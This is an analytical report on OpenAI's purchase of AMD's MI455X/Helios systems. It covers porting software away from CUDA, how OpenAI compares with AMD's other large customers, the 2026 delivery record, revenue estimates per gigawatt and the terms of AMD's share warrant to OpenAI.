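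The model itself is the easiest part to move. Developers usually write it in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them. ROCm supports PyTorch, so most of that code can stay as it is.

Triton, a programming language that OpenAI created and released publicly, makes it easier to move kernels between chips. A programmer writes a kernel as operations on blocks of data, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular chip. The same kernel can run on Nvidia's and AMD's hardware, but the best block size usually differs, so someone has to retune it. AMD (2026) reported in July that it and OpenAI were using Triton with ROCm to tune "GPT-class workloads" for the MI455X and Helios.

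Kernels that OpenAI wrote directly in CUDA are harder to move. AMD has a similar language, HIP, and tools that convert much of the code automatically, but the fastest kernels often rely on features specific to Nvidia's chips, and programmers have to redesign those kernels. OpenAI must also rework how it divides its models among 72 chips, replace Nvidia's communication software and check that AMD's four-bit format does not make the models' answers worse. Outsiders do not know how much of OpenAI's code falls into each group.

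OpenAI's experience with the MI300X will only partly help, because AMD changed the basic design of its processors. Chips and Cheese noted that the MI455X ends a design line of nearly 15 years. Older AMD accelerators ran threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 64, while the MI455X runs them in groups of 32. OpenAI will need to retune the kernels it tuned for the old chips. But Nvidia's chips also use groups of 32, so the change should make it somewhat easier to move code from CUDA.

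The size of OpenAI's order makes this work worthwhile. The first gigawatt will use at least 250,000 chips, so software that runs 10% below its potential would waste the equivalent of at least 25,000 chips, which cost far more than a large team of engineers. A company with a few hundred chips has to do much of the same work for a smaller gain, which is one reason CUDA has protected Nvidia best among smaller customers.

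### Coding agents and the cost of switching

AI coding agents have greatly reduced the effort this work takes in 2026. An agent can write a kernel, run it, measure its speed and try again. Kernels suit this process because a computer can check both their output and their speed. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, told reporters in July that customers rarely mentioned CUDA any more, partly because agents did much of the conversion. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but agents are well suited to this work.

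AMD has built the approach into its own software. In July it introduced ROCm.ai, which gives coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, information about AMD's hardware. One component looks for bottlenecks in a model, rewrites kernels and checks the results without human help. In a demonstration, it made a model from the Chinese company MiniMax 38% faster, according to Fierce Network. A gain that large also shows that the earlier software ran the model well below the speed the hardware allowed.

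On AMD's November call, Su said that one engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had used Claude to get the company's latest model running on MI355X racks over a weekend, with strong performance. Until recently, such work would have taken a team weeks or months.

OpenAI's move to Helios will probably take longer than a weekend. Anthropic already used chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, so its engineers had experience adapting models to different hardware. The MI355X was also a mature product, whereas Helios has a new processor design and a new network. Once a model runs well, OpenAI also has to keep it running for millions of users on thousands of racks, through hardware failures and frequent model updates. In November AMD released ROCm 10, which it said starts large clusters faster and makes long jobs more resilient, so both evidently still needed work.

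Still, the example is good evidence that CUDA is no longer a strong reason for a leading AI lab to stay with Nvidia. OpenAI has its own coding agents and can use them the same way. But they would also make it easier for OpenAI to move work from AMD to another supplier.

### OpenAI's part in the design, and what it will use the chips for

OpenAI influenced the MI455X, but the public record does not show how much. Several features, such as the wide choice of number formats and the option to divide a rack into separate groups, fit OpenAI's request for flexibility, but other customers would have wanted them too. In its technical paper on the chip, AMD credits feedback from customers in general for dozens of improvements. Meta's influence on Helios is easier to identify because AMD built the rack to an open standard that Meta helped develop.

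It is also unclear how OpenAI will divide the chips between inference and training, though the evidence for inference is stronger. OpenAI already ran finished GPT models on the MI300X, and Altman praised the MI450 more firmly for inference than for training. "GPT-class workloads" could mean either. Su said in November that OpenAI and other customers had brought their first Helios racks online and that customers were running their latest models on them, but that does not settle the question either.

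Inference is a more natural place to start than training. OpenAI can move a small share of its users to one rack, compare the results with Nvidia's, and add more racks if the first performs well. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and AMD has less evidence of how Helios performs at that scale. Its claim that the network cards make training 13% faster comes from a simulation of 8,000 chips under ideal conditions, as Fierce Network pointed out. OpenAI may well train models on Helios later, but most of the first gigawatt will probably go to inference.

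## Whether OpenAI is AMD's anchor customer

OpenAI was AMD's anchor customer for Helios when it signed its contract in October 2025. No other company had announced an order that large, and the product was still nine months from launch. OpenAI is now one of several such customers. Meta has promised to buy as much, Anthropic has agreed to a smaller deal, and both had their first racks running at about the same time as OpenAI.

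### What an anchor customer is

An anchor customer is a buyer whose early, large commitment makes a new product worth building at scale and persuades others to buy it. The idea comes from shopping centres, where a developer signs up a department store before building. The store's lease reassures the banks, and its shoppers attract smaller shops.

Data-centre developers use the term similarly. *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* (Bleeker, 2026) describes a deal that could change how Fermi, the developer of a large campus in Texas, finances its whole project. TensorWave, the neocloud that now has a contract with OpenAI, had just leased space there, so it was evidently the customer. The two companies parted three months later, which shows that having an anchor customer does not guarantee that a project will go as planned.

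A product's first customer may not be an anchor, because it may buy only a few early units. The largest customer may not be one either, because it may arrive years later, when the product has already succeeded. A reference customer is one the seller can name publicly to reassure others, though its own order may be small. Luma AI was a reference customer for AMD at CES.

OpenAI has been a reference customer. Brockman appeared with Su at CES, and Sachin Katti, OpenAI's vice-president of compute strategy, joined her at the Helios launch in July 2026. An anchor customer must also commit early, order a lot and influence other buyers. Early delivery matters too, because other companies learn more from racks that work in a customer's data centre than from a signed contract.

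### An early order for a product already under way

OpenAI committed before AMD had a finished chip to show. Oracle placed the other large Helios order that autumn, which was less than a fifth the size of the one gigawatt in OpenAI's binding commitment. Oracle planned to start installing its chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to AMD (2025).

But AMD did not need OpenAI's order to decide to build Helios, since it had shown the design four months before the order. The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026) traces AMD's preparations to August 2024, when it made a $4.9 billion deal for ZT Systems, a server manufacturer with experience building whole racks. The Stack reported that Meta presented Open Rack Wide, the open standard behind Helios, at an industry meeting in October 2025.

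The order could still have changed how many racks AMD planned to make. AMD has to reserve manufacturing capacity at TSMC and buy scarce memory well before it sells a rack, which is less risky when a customer has already promised to buy several thousand. AMD's joint planning with OpenAI fits this account, but AMD has not published how much capacity it reserved for OpenAI or how much it would have reserved without the order.

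Su said that by the spring of 2026 lead customers' forecasts exceeded AMD's initial plans and new customers were discussing further multi-gigawatt projects, according to Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*. She did not name the customers, so OpenAI's part in the higher demand is unknown.

### How OpenAI's order compares with the later ones

AMD announced three more large deals between February and July 2026.

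| Customer | Announced | Volume | Binding part disclosed | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | 1 GW | Second half of 2026 |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 chips at first (about 0.17 GW) | None | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 GW | 1 GW | Not given in AMD's filing |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Undisclosed | None | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | None | First half of 2027 |

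Meta's deal closely resembles OpenAI's. According to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta has made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, directly or through authorized purchasers. Like OpenAI, Meta must buy six gigawatts to earn all the shares under its warrant. On paper, OpenAI has therefore shared the position of AMD's largest customer with Meta since 23 February 2026.

OpenAI and Meta may not be buying the same chip, however. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) reported in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that most of Meta's orders are for a cut-down MI455X. This version has half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks of the standard chip, and each stack has eight layers of memory instead of twelve. If each layer holds as much as in the standard chip, the cut-down version has 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the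 standard amount.

According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's engineers chose this version for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements people see. Meta's laboratory for advanced AI models had no say and does not want it. The analysts expect the choice to sharply reduce Meta's purchases from AMD unless Meta switches to the full chip, and they think the cut-down version has little appeal for anyone else. If they are right, Meta's order supports the standard MI455X less than OpenAI's does. This is the best reason to regard OpenAI as the more important anchor, though it rests on one firm's reporting.

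Anthropic's deal is smaller. Constantin (2026) reported in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* that Anthropic already used the MI355X and would begin installing its first gigawatt of Helios systems in the first half of 2027. TBR nevertheless judged in *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* that this agreement "goes further" than OpenAI's and Meta's plans, partly because Anthropic and AMD will also develop software together. That judgment is hard to accept as a measure of commitment, because OpenAI has a binding order and also works with AMD on software, while AMD has disclosed no binding volume for Anthropic.

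Microsoft's order is the hardest to assess. On 20 July AMD and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would install Helios racks "at scale" in its Azure cloud, but Kampman (2026), in *Microsoft will deploy AMD’s Helios rack-scale AI accelerator ‘at scale’ on Azure*, noted that nobody outside the companies knew how much Microsoft was buying. AMD (2026) said the racks would run inference for frontier models, the most capable ones available. Shan and colleagues believe that OpenAI will be their main user. If so, part of Microsoft's order reflects OpenAI's demand, and it could count towards OpenAI's six gigawatts if Microsoft is an authorized purchaser. Adding the two orders together might then count the same chips twice.

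OpenAI will probably take a third or less of AMD's 2027 deployments, unless it buys more than it has promised. Kovar reported that an analyst on the November 2026 earnings call asked Su about roughly three gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. The first gigawatts for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would account for that amount by themselves. Some of OpenAI's gigawatt should arrive in 2026, and Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller clouds also need a share of the total.

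### The delivery record in 2026

AMD has kept to its public timetable for Helios, but the timetable was loose and the first deliveries were probably small.

In January, Su said that Helios was on track to launch later in the year. In February, SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturing problems would cause a delay. It expected AMD to make only engineering samples and small numbers of racks in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. Mass production and the first output for real users would not begin until the second quarter of 2027.

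Anush Elangovan, who runs software development at AMD, replied on X that the assessment was wrong and that AMD was "on target for 2H 2026". HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* (2026) pointed out that this did not really contradict the report. SemiAnalysis also expected some production in the second half of the year. Elangovan had promised "shipments" in another post, but chip companies use that word for anything from early test parts to full commercial volumes.

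Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-centre business, gave a clearer denial. He told investors that AMD had no significant thermal problem, despite rumours that Helios was overheating, and said he was "highly confident of ramping Helios in high volume" in the second half of the year. The Next Platform, which reported his remarks, found the alleged delay puzzling because AMD had not mentioned one in its results on 3 February. A listed company would have had to disclose a setback of that size. But, as The Next Platform acknowledged, the problem could have arisen after that date.

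AMD began sending sample chips to its lead customers in the spring. On 23 July Su announced that Helios was in full production and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter. Katti said at the same event that OpenAI expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale starting towards the end of this year", The Straits Times reported. AMD said OpenAI would start in the fourth quarter. It also said OpenAI's engineers had already had access to Helios systems for several months.

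Two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues reported that production of the racks was slow, which they blamed on the connections between the chips and the switches. AMD's chips have difficulty sending a clear signal that far through copper, so up to 85% of the links need retimers, small chips that clean up a signal and send it on. Each rack needs more than 550 retimers, which technicians have to tune when they bring the rack into service. AMD also connects parts inside the trays with loose cables, which are slow to install and can fail. Nvidia had the same trouble with its earlier racks and removed such cables from Vera Rubin, but it announced the change too late for AMD to redesign Helios.

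The software was late too. AMD had wanted nightly automated tests of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, to work on the MI455X by the July launch. It missed that date, and Shan and colleagues heard that the new target was October. The delay matters less to OpenAI, which writes much of its own software, than to companies that depend on the open-source programs.

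In November Su said that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. She named, in alphabetical order, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as lead customers that had brought their first Helios racks online. OpenAI was therefore among the first customers to run Helios, but AMD has not said whether any of the five got its racks before the others.

These deliveries disprove part of SemiAnalysis's February forecast. According to Su, customers were using Helios by November, at least five months before SemiAnalysis expected the first production use. The forecast of a slow start to mass production may prove more accurate. If shipments began when Su said they would, the third quarter included only a few weeks of them. Su also said chips had shipped "in volume", but she referred only to "first" racks. She expected a substantial increase in the fourth quarter, when HPE,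 Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were to begin shipping their own versions.

Early racks are also a poor guide to the size of a delivery. Anthropic had racks running by November, although its first gigawatt is not due to start until 2027. OpenAI's early racks could likewise be a small installation for preparing its software. AMD has not published how many racks it has delivered to any customer.

### TensorWave and the search for the first gigawatt

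TensorWave's six-year, 457-megawatt contract with OpenAI, announced on 16 November 2026, is the first detailed public plan for installing OpenAI's AMD chips. The Las Vegas company uses only AMD accelerators. Dina reported that it will install Helios racks reserved for OpenAI at several US sites, with the first capacity due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. The companies did not disclose the price, the number of chips or the locations.

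TensorWave knows AMD's hardware well and was the first public cloud to install the MI300X, but it has never built anything close to this size. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) put TensorWave's installed capacity at 35 megawatts, so the company has to expand about thirteenfold in little more than a year to reach 457. It plans to grow from 225 employees to more than 1,000 by the end of 2027. In June it raised $350 million from investors that included AMD's venture arm.

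TensorWave says it has secured more than two gigawatts of long-term data-centre capacity, but such plans are uncertain. In August Fermi (2026) announced that TensorWave had signed a binding lease at its Texas campus. The first phase was to provide 222 megawatts from the second half of 2027, and the companies intended to expand to more than 650 megawatts. The deal had ended by mid-November, according to Nexithon Technologies. Neither company had linked the site to OpenAI, but 222 megawatts would have covered nearly half of OpenAI's contract, so TensorWave may have had to look elsewhere for some of that capacity.

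The only other outside sites that Nexithon Technologies identified are in Pennsylvania and Arizona, covered by a 20-megawatt agreement with the data-centre company TecFusions. Nobody has connected them to OpenAI either.

None of OpenAI's first gigawatt can therefore be traced to a named site, and at most 457 megawatts can be traced to a named supplier, TensorWave. That figure assumes TensorWave's capacity counts towards the AMD agreement, which Nexithon Technologies notes the companies have not confirmed. It probably does, since Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, said the contract would advance the company's existing partnership with AMD, and TensorWave compared the capacity with the six-gigawatt total.

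The other 543 megawatts or more have no publicly named host. Microsoft is an obvious candidate if Shan and colleagues are right about who will use its racks. OpenAI must also have Helios racks outside TensorWave's new sites, since it had some running before TensorWave's first capacity was due.

TensorWave's schedule also suggests that if all 457 of its megawatts count towards the first gigawatt, OpenAI will not have that whole gigawatt running until about early 2028. OpenAI could reach a gigawatt sooner only if other partners supplied more than 543 megawatts, in which case some of TensorWave's capacity would count towards the second.

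### Whether OpenAI's order brought in the other buyers

Su gave the most direct evidence that it did. In November 2025 she said that interest in Helios had expanded in the previous few weeks, "certainly with some of the announcements" that AMD had made with OpenAI and Oracle, according to Constellation Research. She was in a position to know which customers had inquired. But she was also promoting the product to investors, she credited Oracle as well, and interest is much weaker evidence than an order.

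A company considering AMD would plausibly give weight to OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI had worked on the design, knew the problems of running large models and would suffer badly if the chips failed. OpenAI's order also promised AMD enough sales to justify years of further development, which matters to a buyer that does not want to adapt its software to chips that AMD might soon stop developing.

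OpenAI also helps AMD's other customers in a more practical way. Its engineers work with AMD on Triton, on a newer language called Gluon that gives programmers closer control of the chip, and on LLVM, the compiler software that produces the final instructions. AMD says improvements from this work reach other developers. That is believable because AMD publishes its compiler and most of its kernels openly, though OpenAI presumably keeps its most valuable code to itself.

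The later buyers had other good reasons to choose AMD, above all a shortage of computing power. Nvidia could sell everything it made, and its next chip, Rubin, had supply problems. Shan and colleagues reported that Nvidia had demanded much faster memory for Rubin than the industry standard required. Memory manufacturers had to rework their designs, which delayed production, although they had solved the problem by July. A company that wanted several gigawatts in 2026 and 2027 would have looked at AMD whatever OpenAI did.

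Meta also had a long relationship with AMD. Its February deal amended a purchase agreement the companies had signed in May 2023, more than two years before OpenAI's contract. Meta had helped develop the Helios rack and would probably have bought some of the systems anyway. Oracle's order came too soon after OpenAI's to be a reaction to the announcement, because companies normally negotiate purchases of that size for months. Oracle could have known of OpenAI's plans earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did.

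Microsoft, by contrast, dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, according to Shan and colleagues, and skipped the next two accelerators, the MI325X and the MI355X. An old relationship cannot explain why it came back. Either better hardware and software or the prospect of OpenAI as a tenant may have been enough. If OpenAI turns out to be the main user of the Azure racks, Microsoft's purchase will be the clearest case of a sale that OpenAI brought to AMD, but it would not show that OpenAI's example had persuaded a company with no other connection to OpenAI.

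Anthropic had tried AMD's chips itself. After Claude spent a weekend setting up AMD's servers, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said at the July launch, "Anyone, human or AI, can now build real models on your platform." OpenAI's order would therefore have added little to what Anthropic already knew about the chips.

AMD's financial terms are another strong explanation. AMD gave Meta a warrant for as many shares as OpenAI's, at the same price, and agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026) reported in October that AMD had also agreed to provide credit support for the 222-megawatt first data centre at Fermi's campus. TensorWave and Fermi parted a few weeks later. AMD would hardly have offered so much if OpenAI's name had been enough to attract customers. These incentives do not explain every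 sale, though. AMD's August account of the Microsoft deal mentions no shares or investment.

Meta's contract shows that OpenAI's deal influenced the terms Meta got more than its decision to buy. Meta negotiated after AMD had published the terms it gave OpenAI, and it got the same main numbers. OpenAI's order probably made later buyers somewhat more confident in AMD and may have led some of them to order more, but the evidence does not support the claim that they would not have bought from AMD without it.

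## How much revenue the deal brings AMD

OpenAI's first gigawatt should bring AMD roughly $12 billion to $20 billion, most of it in 2027. Very little of that money had reached AMD's accounts by the end of September 2026. Further revenue depends on whether OpenAI keeps buying, because it has promised to buy only the first gigawatt.

### What AMD forecast

In late 2025, AMD's executives used two revenue figures, "tens of billions" and "over $100 billion", but did not always mean the same thing by them.

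Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, said in the joint statement of October 2025 that she expected the OpenAI partnership to bring in tens of billions of dollars. She gave no time period for that figure, which covered OpenAI alone. A month later Su told analysts that AMD's AI business was heading for "tens of billions in annual revenue in 2027", according to the transcript from AMD (2025). Su's figure is for a single year and covers all of AMD's accelerator customers.

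Reuters reported in October that AMD's executives expected more than $100 billion in revenue over four years from OpenAI and other customers together, because they thought the deal would attract more buyers. On the November call, Su said the partnership would speed up AMD's AI business, "with the potential to generate well over $100 billion in revenue". That could mean revenue from OpenAI alone or from the whole AI business. The October figure included other customers, so headlines that attributed the full $100 billion to OpenAI went beyond what AMD had said.

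Su also spoke of "potential" over "the next few years". OpenAI's purchases could not come close to $100 billion unless they included most of the five gigawatts it is not obliged to buy.

### When a gigawatt becomes revenue

AMD booked no revenue when OpenAI signed the deal. Under American accounting rules, a company records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, which for computer hardware is usually when the seller ships or delivers them. Until then, AMD's chips, memory and unfinished systems count as inventory. AMD had $11.5 billion of inventory at the end of September 2026, according to Eastmoney, mainly because it was preparing for data-centre orders.

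AMD can book the revenue long before OpenAI uses the racks. If TensorWave buys a rack for OpenAI, AMD records the sale when TensorWave takes delivery, even if the building has no power yet. OpenAI then pays TensorWave over six years, but AMD has already been paid, so it has to sell another rack the next year to match that revenue.

The price of a finished rack may also be higher than AMD's revenue from it. AMD sold its rack-building business to the manufacturer Sanmina in October 2025 and made Sanmina its lead manufacturing partner for Helios. Dell, HPE and others build the racks too. If AMD sells chips to a manufacturer that then sells the complete rack, the manufacturer keeps part of the price. AMD has not said how it splits the money with these companies.

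### Two estimates of revenue per gigawatt

The simplest estimate uses AMD's own guidance of "well over" $100 billion. If all of that came from OpenAI's six gigawatts, each gigawatt would bring in about $17 billion or more. If the figure includes other customers, each of OpenAI's gigawatts could bring in less.

The other method starts from the price of a rack. The analyst firm Futurum estimated that price at $5 million to $5.5 million for Helios, according to *AMD Is Reportedly Pricing Its Helios Rack 40% Above NVIDIA's Second-Gen Rubin* (Saleem, July 2026). AMD has not published a price. When AMD showed Helios at an industry meeting in October 2025, TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree?* called it a $3 million rack.

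A gigawatt powers about 4,080 Helios racks, or 3,400 if it has to cover a whole site.

| Basis | Gigawatt of racks only | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million a rack | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 million a rack | $20 billion | $17 billion |
| $5.5 million a rack | $22 billion | $19 billion |
| AMD's $100 billion over six gigawatts | about $17 billion or more | about $17 billion or more |

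Futurum's lower price matches AMD's guidance almost exactly if the contract measures power for the whole site. If it measures the racks alone, as AMD's filing suggests, Futurum's prices are $3 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt higher than AMD's guidance. The manufacturers' share and a discount for OpenAI could each explain part of that gap. Memory also became more expensive in the nine months between AMD's guidance and Futurum's later estimate.

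Futurum's estimate is probably too high for large buyers. Futurum put Nvidia's competing Rubin rack at $3.5 million to $4 million, which would make Helios about 40% more expensive. But AMD claims that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar, which is possible only if it costs less per hour than Nvidia's rack. A customer who paid 40% more for the rack would almost certainly get fewer tokens per dollar. Unless AMD's claim is badly wrong, its main customers pay well below $5 million.

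A range of $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt allows for these doubts. Six gigawatts would then bring AMD $72 billion to $120 billion, so $100 billion from OpenAI alone is possible. That would require OpenAI to complete the programme, and later racks to earn AMD about as much per gigawatt as Helios.

### The results up to late 2026

AMD was growing quickly before OpenAI's racks contributed significantly to its revenue. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025, up 34%, including $16.6 billion from data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion, including $8.5 billion from data centres, according to Blackwood (2026) in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. Analysts had expected total revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center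 revenue growth*.

Server CPU sales grew faster than accelerator sales, so that growth can't simply be credited to OpenAI. Kovar reported Su as saying that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled, while the data-centre segment as a whole grew by 97%. The rest of the segment, which is mostly accelerators, must therefore have grown by less than 97%. AMD did begin shipping Helios in the same quarter, but five lead customers shared those first shipments.

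The fourth quarter should look different. AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion, give or take 3%, and expected its AI chips to bring in more than its server CPUs. These two forecasts allow a rough estimate of accelerator sales:

1. AMD's other businesses, mainly PC and games chips, brought in $4.8 billion in the third quarter. If that stays the same, data centres will bring in about $12.2 billion.
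2. If AI chips earn more than server CPUs, they must account for over half of that, or at least $6 billion.
3. Server CPUs earned at least $4.3 billion in the third quarter, when they were still ahead. If they earn no less in the fourth, AI chips can bring in at most about $8 billion.

At $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, $6 billion to $8 billion would pay for 0.3 to 0.7 gigawatts. That is the most AMD could deliver to all its customers combined in the quarter, and the actual amount will be lower because AMD still sells older accelerators. OpenAI will probably have received only a small part of its first gigawatt by the end of 2026.

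AMD's profit will not rise in proportion to its revenue from Helios. AMD's management told a Citi conference in September that its data-centre GPUs had lower margins than the company's average, according to 杨 in *AMD大涨6%！Helios超额订单回击算力需求见顶论，翻倍上调2030年AI市场规模预期*. AMD expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to slip from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter. At that margin, the first gigawatt of OpenAI's chips would bring $7 billion to $11 billion in gross profit, but the true figure is smaller because GPUs have lower margins. AMD must also deduct the cost of the warrants it gave its customers, which reduced its third-quarter profit by $1.1 billion.

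### What AMD expects in 2027

In November 2026 AMD forecast that its revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027, over twice its earlier long-term target. It also expected data centres to provide more than 80% of its revenue. EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026) pointed out that the data-centre share was close to what AMD had already predicted, so the growth forecast was the bigger surprise.

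AMD's reported quarterly revenue and its fourth-quarter forecast add up to about $52 billion for 2026. Growth of 80% would take that to $94 billion, of which at least $75 billion would come from data centres, more than four times what they brought in during 2025.

These forecasts also help check the revenue per gigawatt. AMD expects server CPU revenue to double in 2027. It doesn't publish the 2026 figure, but data-centre revenue should be a little over $33 billion that year, and server CPUs probably account for $17 billion to $19 billion of it. Doubling that gives $34 billion to $38 billion, which leaves $37 billion to $41 billion for AI chips. An analyst on the November call mentioned roughly three gigawatts of AMD deployments in 2027, which would mean $12 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt.

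This is lower than the $17 billion from AMD's 2025 guidance, for several possible reasons. AMD said "more than" 80% both times, so actual revenue could be higher. Meta's order would also lower the average if it is mostly for the cut-down chip that Shan and colleagues described, which should be cheaper. And AMD will have counted some of the chips that customers install in early 2027 in its 2026 revenue. On the other hand, AMD will still sell some older accelerators in 2027, so Helios will bring in less than the full $37 billion to $41 billion.

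The three gigawatts are also uncertain. In the reply Kovar quoted, Su gave no number of her own, but she said AMD knew "which data centers and which locations" the GPUs were going to. That is a good sign for the plan, though data centers often open late. A delay might not reduce AMD's revenue if the customer had already taken delivery, but a customer without power for its racks would probably postpone its next order.

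### How much of it comes from OpenAI

AMD does not publish how much it earns from OpenAI, and its future accounts may not show it either. American companies have to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but AMD counts whoever buys the chips as the customer. If TensorWave, Microsoft and other cloud companies each buy some of the racks OpenAI uses, OpenAI could account for well over 10% of AMD's sales without appearing in that disclosure.

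OpenAI's share of AMD's 2026 revenue must be small. If Helios makes up half of AMD's AI sales in the fourth quarter, it will bring in $3 billion to $4 billion. OpenAI is one of five lead customers, so a reasonable guess is that it accounts for a fifth to a third of that. This comes to between $600 million and $1.3 billion, or about 1 to 3% of AMD's revenue for the year.

It is reasonable to assume that AMD will deliver between half a gigawatt and one gigawatt for OpenAI in 2027. To finish on schedule, TensorWave alone needs most of the racks for its 457 megawatts that year. The upper figure assumes that other hosts take nearly as much again. At $12 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would bring AMD $6 billion to $17 billion, or 6 to 18% of AMD's expected revenue. OpenAI would account for 15 to 45% of AMD's AI chip revenue, most likely a quarter to a third.

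OpenAI could buy more than this. 杨 reported that AMD's core Helios customers, Meta and two unnamed AI labs, had all forecast more demand than they first agreed to. The labs are almost certainly OpenAI and Anthropic, because no other lab has announced an agreement of that size with AMD. The article's headline calls the extra demand "orders", but the text refers to forecasts, which customers can revise. If OpenAI received 1.5 gigawatts in 2027, it would account for half of the planned three gigawatts.

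OpenAI also chose AMD's EPYC server CPUs, which are outside the deal, to run alongside the first accelerators of its own design, Kovar reported. Those sales would count as server revenue, and AMD will earn something from them even when OpenAI uses the chips it is developing as an alternative to GPUs.

While supply is short, the deal probably adds much less to AMD's revenue than OpenAI spends. The gap would probably narrow if other buyers became scarce. AMD said in November that demand exceeded supply. If that lasts through 2027, AMD could sell many of OpenAI's racks to other customers, so the deal would add less than the full $6 billion to $17 billion that year. But without OpenAI's early order, AMD might have planned for less production and had fewer racks to sell. Nobody outside AMD can measure these two effects.

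### Dependence on a few customers

Investors worried about AMD's reliance on OpenAI from the start. On the November 2025 call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS said OpenAI could provide about half of AMD's data-centre GPU revenue in 2027 and 2028, and asked how risky that was. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether OpenAI could work with so many chip suppliers at once, given its limited power and money.

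Su replied to Arcuri that a broad set of customers was "a very key foundation" of the business, and that AMD was arranging enough supply for several customers of similar size in those two years. She told Arya that work on the first gigawatt was well under way. She did not directly address whether OpenAI could pay, which is the larger question about the later gigawatts.

Her answer to Arcuri has held up well. Within nine months AMD had also signed Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI accounts for 43% of the 14 gigawatts in the three agreements, which Converge Digest listed in its coverage of the Helios launch. Arcuri's estimate of half was reasonable in 2025, but it now looks too high unless OpenAI buys early or Meta cuts back.

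But AMD still depends on very few companies. If OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic took only half of its first gigawatt in 2027 and AMD found no other buyer, AMD would lose at least $6 billion, or over 6% of its expected revenue for the year.

During a shortage, AMD could probably find that buyer, because Helios is a standard design and other cloud companies want more of the racks than AMD can make. The danger is much greater if demand for AI falls generally, because that would hurt all of AMD's large customers at once. AMD would have fewer buyers for the racks and would be left with expensive inventory. It would also lose money as an investor, since it bought $1 billion of Meta's shares in October 2026 and is investing in Anthropic.

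AMD's server CPUs offer some protection because they go to many more customers and should bring in well over a third of the company's revenue in 2027. But Su attributes much of their recent growth to AI agents, so a slump in AI would reduce those sales too. AMD's PC business is too small to make up for the lost sales, and AMD expects the PC market to shrink by at least 10% in 2027.

AMD plans to add more than $40 billion of revenue in a single year, and a large part of that depends on three customers installing their first gigawatts on time. These forecasts are better evidence of the risk than the warning in AMD's results about the "loss of a significant customer". That warning is weak evidence about OpenAI because AMD used the same words in February and August 2026, in a long standard list that also includes currency movements and climate change.

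## The warrant: what AMD gives OpenAI in return

AMD has promised OpenAI up to 160 million new shares at one cent each. OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys the full six gigawatts of chips and AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, while AMD would have earned roughly $72 billion to $120 billion from the chips. The warrant is in effect a discount, and AMD's other shareholders pay for it by owning a smaller part of the company. OpenAI has not received any shares yet.

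### What OpenAI gets for a cent

Companies often set a warrant's exercise price close to the market price when they sign it, so the holder profits only if the shares rise. OpenAI would pay one cent per share, or $1.6 million for all 160 million shares, so it would gain nearly the whole value of each share. One cent is the lowest price the contract allows because it equals the par value of AMD's shares, a nominal minimum that a company sets in its charter.

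OpenAI cannot vote or collect dividends until AMD issues the shares. If AMD splits its stock or pays a dividend in the meantime, it generally has to increase the number of shares the warrant covers so OpenAI does not lose out.

OpenAI also can't raise money by selling the warrant early. Under the terms AMD filed, OpenAI may transfer it only within its own corporate group. The main exception applies if OpenAI's lawyers advise that a stake this large puts it at risk of becoming an investment company, the American legal category for companies that mainly hold securities. OpenAI may then transfer the warrant or the shares to outside investors.

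The shares are much easier to sell once AMD has issued them. OpenAI can sell them on the stock market, but needs AMD's consent to knowingly sell to anyone on a secret list of restricted buyers.

### How one tranche vests

OpenAI has to meet two sets of conditions for each tranche. The first makes the shares vest, and the second makes them exercisable, meaning OpenAI can claim them. The warrant treats the two separately, but the companies' joint statement described both as vesting.

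AMD has not disclosed the number of tranches or their sizes. Suppose the first contains 20 million shares:

1. AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450-series products to OpenAI or to companies that buy on its behalf.
2. AMD's share price reaches the target for that tranche. AMD also mentions "stock performance thresholds", which it does not explain. The 20 million shares then vest.
3. OpenAI meets further technical and commercial conditions. The joint statement described them as milestones "required to enable AMD deployments at scale", which could mean having the software or the data centres ready. The shares are now exercisable.
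4. OpenAI sends AMD a form and pays $200,000. It can also pay by giving up some of the shares.
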